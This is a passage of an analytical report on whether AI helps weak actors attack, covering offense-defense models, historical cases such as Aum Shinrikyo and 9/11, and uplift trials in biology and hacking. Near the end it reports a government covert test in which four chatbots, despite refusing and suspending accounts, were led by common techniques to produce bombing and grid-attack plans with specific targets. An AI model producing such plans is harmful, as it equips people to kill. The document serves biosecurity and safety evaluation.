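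Better tools on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call this offensive-then-defensive scaling in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. When both sides have weak tools, they seldom find the same flaws, so the defender's work does little to hinder the attacker. With much better tools, the defender finds nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has suggested that tools will eventually find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software.

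The later advantage disappears if defenders find flaws but do not fix them. The table shows the average number of flaws the attacker can use when the defender fixes all, four-fifths or half of those it finds.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes 80% | Fixes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

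A defender who fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds never reaches the turning point, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. The last column also applies to a defender who fixes every flaw it finds but is only half as likely as the attacker to find each one. A small hospital with old software may be in the last column while a large technology company facing the same attackers is in the first.

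A weak actor with low-capability AI may find far fewer flaws than a well-equipped defender and still find one it can use. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds each with a probability of 0.1 while the defender independently finds and fixes each with a probability of 0.9, the attacker ends up with 1 usable flaw on average. The chance that it has at least one is about 63 percent, and one may be enough for an attack.

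That result depends on the two sides searching independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they think highly optimized tools may make this overlap more likely. A defender could take the open-weight model an attacker is likely to use, run it on its own software first, and fix the flaws it finds.

The pattern holds only if defenders can stop an attack at any point they fully cover and can eventually cover every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. Nine percent of the missiles get through, so an attack with 10 missiles lands about 1 hit and an attack with 100 lands 9, even though the defender has fired ten times as many interceptors. The defender cannot surround the ship with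 interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. For drone swarms, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that defenders would eventually gain the advantage, because drones can hover and coordinate, but they consider this far from certain.

The paper leaves attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to later research. Its conditions suggest that shootings and bombings in public places will stay in the phase that favors attackers, because no country can guard every café and bus. More spending by both sides would not change that unless defenders used the money to stop attackers before they chose a target.

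The model also covers only increases in the quantity of things that already exist, such as drones or discovered flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe grant that AI's greatest effect might come from a kind of attack that nobody has foreseen. People have been bad at predicting such changes. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense.

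### Why cyber conflict has no single balance

The 100-flaw example covers one part of one kind of conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, takes a broader view. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had gathered separately. Lohn then considered how AI might affect each one and listed 44 likely effects. Some help attackers, some help defenders and many could go either way, so there is no single answer for the whole field. The method was structured brainstorming, and Lohn calls the judgments preliminary. Even estimates of the basic costs of offensive operations have differed by a factor of a million.

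AI may give technical expertise to terrorists, who have historically had little of it. The same expertise would be available to small organizations that cannot afford security staff, including many that run critical infrastructure. Lohn thinks these organizations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to attack. Whether low-skilled attackers become more dangerous therefore depends on whether defenses improve faster than attackers do.

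Installing fixes is often a bigger problem than writing them. An update may require a restart or break something the organization relies on, so administrators delay. Lohn expects AI to help more by testing updates and speeding their installation than by writing them faster. If so, AI could move a defender from the right-hand column of the table toward the left. But AI is also increasing the amount of software that needs protection, and organizations are adding AI components that attackers can manipulate.

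Lohn also describes a contest in which a superior defending AI deals with a million possible weaknesses and an inferior attacking AI finds only a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker needs only one of its thousand to lie outside the defender's million. But if the defender finds everything the attacker does, the attacker has no way in. Researchers could measure how much the discoveries of strong and weak models overlap, and this overlap matters more to weak actors than the size of the frontier models' lead.

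Even after finding a flaw, an attacker inside someone else's network has to avoid being noticed. Running a large AI model there, or sending large amounts of data out to one, may alert the defender, who can use as much computing power as they can afford. The attacker's need for stealth does not protect widely used open-source code, which attackers can study on their own machines.

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) that the balance between offense and defense also depends on how well organizations manage complicated technology. She defines that balance as the benefit of attacking minus its cost, compared with the benefit of defending minus its cost. On that definition, one can assess the balance only for particular operations between particular adversaries. Attackers have appeared to hold the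 advantage mainly because their goals were simpler and defenders were badly managed. A defender has full access to its own systems and can check software before using it, scan continually for flaws and install updates promptly.

Attackers lose much of their advantage when they want to cause physical damage. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Intelligence was the main expense, because the attackers couldn't sabotage the machinery covertly without knowing how engineers ran that particular plant, and much of that knowledge is tacit. Slayton still warns against complacency, because both sides valued the outcome far more than what they spent, and a determined attacker may be willing to spend more than the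 attack costs the defender.

Two powerful states could afford that price, but a weak actor usually could not. Skilled labor was the main cost on both sides, and AI can make the programming much cheaper. AI can less easily supply what a plant's engineers know but have never written down. Cheap AI should therefore help a weak actor more with stealing data or locking up a company's computers than with precisely sabotaging machinery. Cruder damage, such as shutting a system down, requires less of the engineers' knowledge.

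## What weak actors did before chatbots

Small groups have taken up new weapons before, so history provides a partial test of these models. In *Power to the People*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin presents a theory of "lethal empowerment", with which she tries to predict which new technologies will become popular tools of political violence.

Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* contrasts closed technological revolutions with open ones. In a closed revolution, such as the one that produced radar and nuclear weapons, the technology is so expensive, difficult and secret that governments can decide who gets it. In an open revolution, anyone can buy the technology, alter it and find new uses for it. Small groups tend to adopt weapons that are cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and easy to modify, which are rarely the most advanced ones.

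### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel meant dynamite for industry. It was too unstable for long-range artillery, so armies had little use for it, and anarchists and revolutionaries got ahead of soldiers in making small bombs. Nobel quickly lost control of his invention, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book. Despite his patents, competitors brought out as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railroads wanted. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings. The vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to the military affairs website War on the Rocks. The supply of explosives therefore seems to have mattered, although the factories probably stood near the cities where bombers would have looked for targets anyway.

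The AK-47 rifle began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948 and at first kept it even from allies such as North Korea. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Union began to use the rifles as a kind of currency abroad. Factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making them, and Yugoslavia copied the design by taking it apart. Cronin links the rifle's spread to rebels winning more civil wars. They won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the rifle is not the only reason, since colonial empires were also collapsing and the superpowers armed and trained many rebels.

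Randall Law, who introduces the reviews, considers AI, drones and 3D printers the modern equivalents of dynamite. A reviewer for Air University Press calls this kind of comparison a significant leap, because dynamite and the AK-47 were lethal from the start and most consumer technology is not. Deborah Avant objects that low cost and ease of use help people with good intentions just as much. She also wonders why Cronin chose dynamite and the AK-47. Both spread widely, and a fair test of the theory would include cheap, simple and dangerous technologies that armed groups ignored. Neither weapon let a small group kill thousands of people at once, so the two cases are mainly evidence about ordinary attacks.

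### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill on a huge scale, and researchers know an unusual amount about how the attempt went wrong. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, by a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. One of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion.

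Asahara first preached that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The cult's violence also grew in stages. Members secretly burned the body of a follower who had drowned by accident, then killed his best friend, who wanted to leave. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The cult seems to have turned to mass killing after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

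Some of the cult's projects were close to science fiction. It bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium, and members took an interest in giant space mirrors that would reflect the sun's rays. The biological program was more serious. In 1990 members drove trucks past two American naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid meant to be deadly. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1993 the cult sprayed a different biological agent from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbors complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until 1995.

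A nerve agent worked better. The cult killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in 1994, according to Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, and used it again on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack sickened more than 6,000 people and killed 14, the last of whom died in 2020, according to iNFOnews.ca's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025).

The cult's biological program failed more from inexperience than from a lack of money or motivation. Its head had trained in veterinary medicine and then in virology, and had little practical experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which he thought mattered less in chemistry. Bleek adds that if the cult had overcome its first obstacle, it would probably have failed at the next one or the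 one after that. Such failures are to be expected when a novice attempts a project with many steps.

Bad organization made the cult's problems worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were remarkably lax but still disrupted the work. When they arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that secrecy holds back weapons programs in general because it limits the spread of knowledge among the people who need it.

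A chatbot might have supplied some of the missing expertise, but the cult ignored information it already had. Members tested the first liquid on mice, which stayed healthy, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. One man reportedly fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of illness. Better advice would have been of limited use because nobody wanted to tell the leader that a project had failed.

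*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had alleged. Asahara, the cult's leader, came to a similar view and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. But Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group may be more competent. Aum also kept trying for years after its first failures.

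### September 11

In 2001, 19 al Qaeda members killed nearly 3,000 people without advanced weapons of their own. They seized four airliners and used the aircraft and their fuel to do the damage. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000. In the United States they spent it mainly on flight lessons, living expenses and travel, and none of the wire transfers raised much suspicion. The total excludes the cost of the training camps, which al Qaeda ran anyway. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the commission staff's estimate that al Qaeda's entire budget was $30 million a year.

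For the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, estimated that the deaths, lasting illness, destroyed property and lost business cost the United States well over $100 billion in 2025 dollars. The magazine also attributes roughly $1 trillion in homeland security spending and $1 trillion for the war in Afghanistan to the attacks. A Brown University study put the total at $8 trillion, but it counted much more, including interest and veterans' future health care.

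In 2025 dollars, the plot cost about $0.9 million and al Qaeda's yearly budget was about $55 million, as the table shows.

| What the attackers spent | What the attack cost the United States | Cost per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| The plot alone | Direct damage, $100 billion | About $110,000 |
| The plot alone | Direct damage, homeland security and Afghanistan, $2.1 trillion | About $2.3 million |
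| One year of al Qaeda's budget | Direct damage, $100 billion | About $1,800 |

Even the lowest of these ratios is enormous, but they all come from the deadliest terrorist attack in modern history, and a fair average would include failed plots. Most of the $2.1 trillion is also money the United States chose to spend in response, though City Journal's author considers a vigorous response justified. Some early damage estimates were also too high. NBC DFW's *Study: bin Laden's Strategy Was Short Lived* reported that researchers at the University of Southern California put the loss of economic output at $35 billion to $109 billion, compared with earlier estimates of up to $500 billion.

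The offense-defense balance also depends on what it would have cost to prevent the attack, so damage per dollar doesn't measure it. Stronger cockpit doors would have cost a tiny fraction of $100 billion. The method also stopped working that morning. Passengers on the fourth plane heard about the others by phone and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field.

Aum had laboratories, trained scientists and far more money than the plot required, and its nerve agent killed 22 people. Al Qaeda's hijackers, with flight lessons and a well-chosen target, killed more than a hundred times as many. Planning and discipline mattered more than technical sophistication in these cases, though two cases are too few to settle much.

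### The size of the largest attacks

The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next-deadliest attack in the records up to 2007. Whether they were a freak event or something to expect now and then depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the chance of killing x or more fell roughly in proportion to x^−1.4, so a tenfold increase in deaths made an attack about 25 times as rare. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the decline is much slower than if, for example, every 20 additional deaths made an attack half as likely. In that case, an attack that killed 2,749 people, the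 toll in New York on September 11, 2001, would be about 137 halvings away from one that killed ten and would practically never happen.

Clauset and Woodard removed September 11 from the data and fitted this curve to 10,000 random resamplings of the remaining attacks, to see how much the answer depended on a few large events. On average, an attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The chance of at least one such attack among 13,274 is 1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274, or about 30 percent. Two other curves that fit the data about equally well gave 11 and 19 percent, and a more flexible version of the first gave 35 percent. These estimates are rough, but none of them implies that an attack as deadly as September 11 was very unlikely.

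They also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. The chance was 4 to 12 percent if the world had about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. No single attack in those years matched the New York toll, which fits the two lower scenarios well.

Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8 percent, so more attacks meant more severe ones. If that pattern lasts, AI that only made ordinary attacks more common would also make a very large one more likely.

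Assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, extending the same curve gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 a year of an attack that kills a million people. Clauset and Woodard do not extend the curve that far, and there is little reason to trust the result. Nearly all the attacks in the data involved weapons such as bombs and guns, which could not kill a million people in one attack, while a contagious disease would spread in a way the data do not cover. Even within the data, nobody knows why the pattern is so regular. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, call it a puzzle because individual attacks depend so much on chance and local events.

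### Has the balance ever shifted?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds a similar stability over a much longer period. Between 1400 and 2013, war deaths per capita varied widely from year to year but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet by 2023 computer viruses and ransomware still did not threaten a large share of the internet economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

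Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to secure the computers used for hacking, so a technology that makes attacking easier does not favor one side for long. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the essay that this does not apply to somebody who wants to destroy the world with a disease, because such a person has nothing to defend. The explanation may therefore hold for most wars but not for the weak actors Bostrom and Torres worry about.

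War deaths are also a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* notes that a strong defense can prolong a war and so raise the death toll, as in the First World War. It also finds that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several did in each later century. One reader replied that this may only be because later wars involved more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 percent of the local population but barely affected the global figure.

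Outcomes can also stay stable while the cost of defense rises. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* considers a case in which $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would buy any protection that cost less than the carriers, so few ships would sink, but it would be paying much more to keep them afloat. Extra homeland security spending, which City Journal puts at about $60 billion a year by the mid-2010s, may be a real example. This kind of adjustment requires a defense that works and enough time to install it.

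The lack of biological attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. With the illustrative figures from the table of able people, if cheap biotechnology had raised their number from 1,000 to 100,000, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would have risen a hundredfold, to 1 percent. There would still be an 82 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in twenty years.

### Missing cases

Very few groups have attempted anything catastrophic. Bleek finds only one close parallel to Aum's biological program, the letters containing a biological agent that someone mailed to American news media and Congress in 2001. The letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government laboratory sent them, but the case never came to trial. If the FBI was right, one trained insider succeeded where a rich cult had failed, as we would expect if tacit knowledge is important.

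Other attempts may have gone unrecorded. The authorities missed Aum's biological attacks at the time, and the cult might have kept them secret for good if it had not gone on to attack the subway. A group that failed unnoticed and then gave up would not appear in any database. Such cases would mean that there have been more attempts than the record suggests and that a smaller share of them succeeded. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about plots they have stopped and about their own hacking, which makes Tabarrok's claim about computer security hard to check.

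All of these attackers had to get their expertise from books, training or other people. Clauset and Woodard assume that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same, but they name technology among the things likely to change them. Aum lacked a practical skill that AI may or may not be able to teach. Flattery, short attention spans and fear of the police also hindered it, and would have done so even with an excellent teacher.

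## Experiments on whether AI helps novices

Over the past three years, researchers have run experiments to see whether AI can give novices skills of the kind that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

In a typical uplift experiment, researchers recruit people with little relevant training and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Random assignment spreads traits such as determination roughly evenly between the two groups. If people chose for themselves, the more determined ones might pick AI and make it look more useful than it is. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so everyone attempts the same harmless task that needs similar skills, such as growing ordinary cells or breaking into a practice computer system. Graders score the results without knowing who had AI, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores.

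A small trial can miss a real difference. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent, and each group has 20 people. On average, one person succeeds without AI and two succeed with it, but there is about a 39 percent chance that the AI group does no better than the group without AI. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when AI had no effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by that standard (80 percent statistical power), the trial would need about 340 people per group. If AI doubled the chance of success from 20 to 40 percent instead, about 65 people per group would be enough.

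The first studies, published in 2024, found little uplift. RAND had 15 small teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with AI models from the summer of 2023 and plans made with the internet alone, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

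### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner in the laboratory, and earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that resembled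 steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Staff gave the participants safety training but did not teach them the methods. Participants knew only the goal of each task and had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before anyone graded them.

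Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce this difference. The margin of error is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and biologists beforehand, who also expected far more people to succeed than did. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that AI gives no help.

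Partial results mostly favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference, although people who stay to the end may differ from those who drop out. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

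They then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The range includes both no effect and a doubling, but not a tripling. Amodei's estimate for Anthropic's models at about that time was a doubling or tripling. The comparison is loose, because he was estimating success in several areas relevant to biological weapons and the trial measured separate laboratory tasks.

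### Written and computer-based tasks

AI helped far more with biology problems that people could solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or without it. The other ten, who came from fields such as English and philosophy, answered questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. This let the researchers compare each person's work with and without AI, though the assignment was not random.

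AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent range of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which is about 0.05 at 5 percent accuracy and a little over 0.2 at 17 percent.

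Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for the experts and 5 percent for novices without AI. The experts also worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the tests, the AI models scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so some novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. About 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

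The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it. Everyone doing this task had received the paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's value elsewhere lay in finding the right information. However, the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section, so the result is not a clean test of that idea.

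AI developers also run trials before they release a model, and publish the results in a document called a system card. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write complete instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people who used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced complete instructions, and even the best attempt contained two critical errors.

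Groups this small can give erratic results. Ten people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to spread their 16 hours over, while the other groups had three.

In Anthropic's second trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. Independent experts judged that no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. All ten participants had AI, so the experts had to judge how much it helped without a comparison group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticized earlier trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for lacking comparison groups, having small samples and using methods so different that their results can't be compared.

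*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a much larger trial by Amazon, in which 527 people without a relevant degree wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had AI from the start and another had only the internet. A third group wrote plans with the internet and then revised them with AI. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

Amazon counted uplift as material only if AI raised at least one score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Experts rated 19 to 69 percent of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction, depending on the type of weapon, so such instruction often added little to what people could manage with public sources. Amazon's rule makes false alarms unlikely but could miss real help, such as when AI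 improves revised plans but not new ones. After the trial, Amazon added safeguards, retested the model under the same framework, and found no material uplift.

Hacking, like the work in Zhang's study, is done entirely on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much AI helps with it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of them with AI, attempted three practice attacks. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

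The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so AI may have been better at helping them start than at helping them finish. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times.

### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

The usual explanation for the gap between computer-based and hands-on biology is tacit knowledge. A novice can copy a correct answer into a test without understanding it, but at the bench they have to do the work and notice when it is going wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. Participants who had AI found it less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

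But tacit knowledge does not explain everything. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Most participants in the hacking trial could not complete the harder attacks, even though these required no manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks: the models often gave wrong advice. Their analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the task, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

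But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, which is about twice the rate for all 56. The others would have failed even with perfect technique. Some of them might also have failed at the practical stage even if they had chosen correctly, so 41 percent is probably too high for the group as a whole.

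Better models could correct this kind of mistake without teaching anyone a manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the errors and handled badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift, but this hasn't been tested.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The cell-growing result supports them on basic skills. But only 5 to 7 percent of novices finished all three core tasks, even with a working laboratory and the supplies they needed. Aum's members also struggled to grow bacteria, a fairly basic skill, after years of trying. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine in a long project.

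### The models in the trials

Most of these trials tested models that developers have since replaced with better ones.

| Trial | Published | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | February 2026 | Leading models of June 2025, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology | February 2026 | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
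| Anthropic, written biology | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | May 2026 | o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 |
| Amazon, written attack plans | July 2026 | One unnamed model before its release |

The newest model in the table, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026. Anthropic had a more capable successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, by September, according to its *System Card* (2026).

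The age of the models matters a great deal for weak actors. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a gaming graphics card could run models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If that still holds, a model on a home computer in December 2026 roughly matches the frontier of early 2026 and is probably better than anything the laboratory participants used. The laboratory result describes AI that was at the frontier at the time but would now count as low-capability.

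Developers have acted without waiting for new trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic has since concluded from its own assessments that a later model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant help in biology.

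GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, calls for new trials every six months. It attributes the slow pace mainly to a shortage of people who can organize such trials, and less to cost.

### Average novices and rare attackers

Randomized trials are good at measuring how much AI helps the average motivated novice, but much worse at finding the rare people it helps a great deal. Suppose AI turns one novice in 1,000 from a certain failure into a success. A group of 77 has only about a 7 percent chance of including such a person, and a single extra success would not be statistically significant. A million users would include about a thousand such people, though hardly any of them would want to hurt anyone.

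Another limit is the study's length. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about four weeks of full-time work, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks at home. A patient attacker could learn from many more failures, and might also learn to use AI better than participants who had four hours of training in it.

Other features of the laboratory trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Participants also did not have to hide from the police. GovAI's author does not know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

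Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can recognize bad advice and ask better questions. When more than a dozen specialists tested Mythos Preview, the typical one judged that it saved meaningful time, and only two biology experts rated it as highly as a knowledgeable colleague. Most could work with the model toward a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. Anthropic did not compare them with specialists who lacked AI, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. GovAI's author recommends piloting trials of expert uplift now. The laboratory trial could not measure expert uplift because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

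## Tests of what AI systems will and can do

Trials with human volunteers take months to organize, so researchers more often test AI systems without them. Some tests measure whether a model will answer a harmful request, and others measure whether it can do the harmful work.

An attacker needs a model that will answer their requests and answer them correctly, so the most capable model is not always the most useful one. Suppose a frontier chatbot refuses 95 percent of an attacker's requests and answers the rest correctly, while an older model without safeguards answers everything and is right half the time. From 100 requests, the attacker gets 5 correct answers from the chatbot and 50 from the older model. But the older model also gives 50 wrong answers, which a novice may not be able to tell from the right ones.

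### A covert test of four chatbots

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators worked with outside experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced a plan with specific targets in less than 12 hours. Both bombing plans included an exact date and time.

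In every case the prompts set off the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO does not say which chatbot produced which plan.

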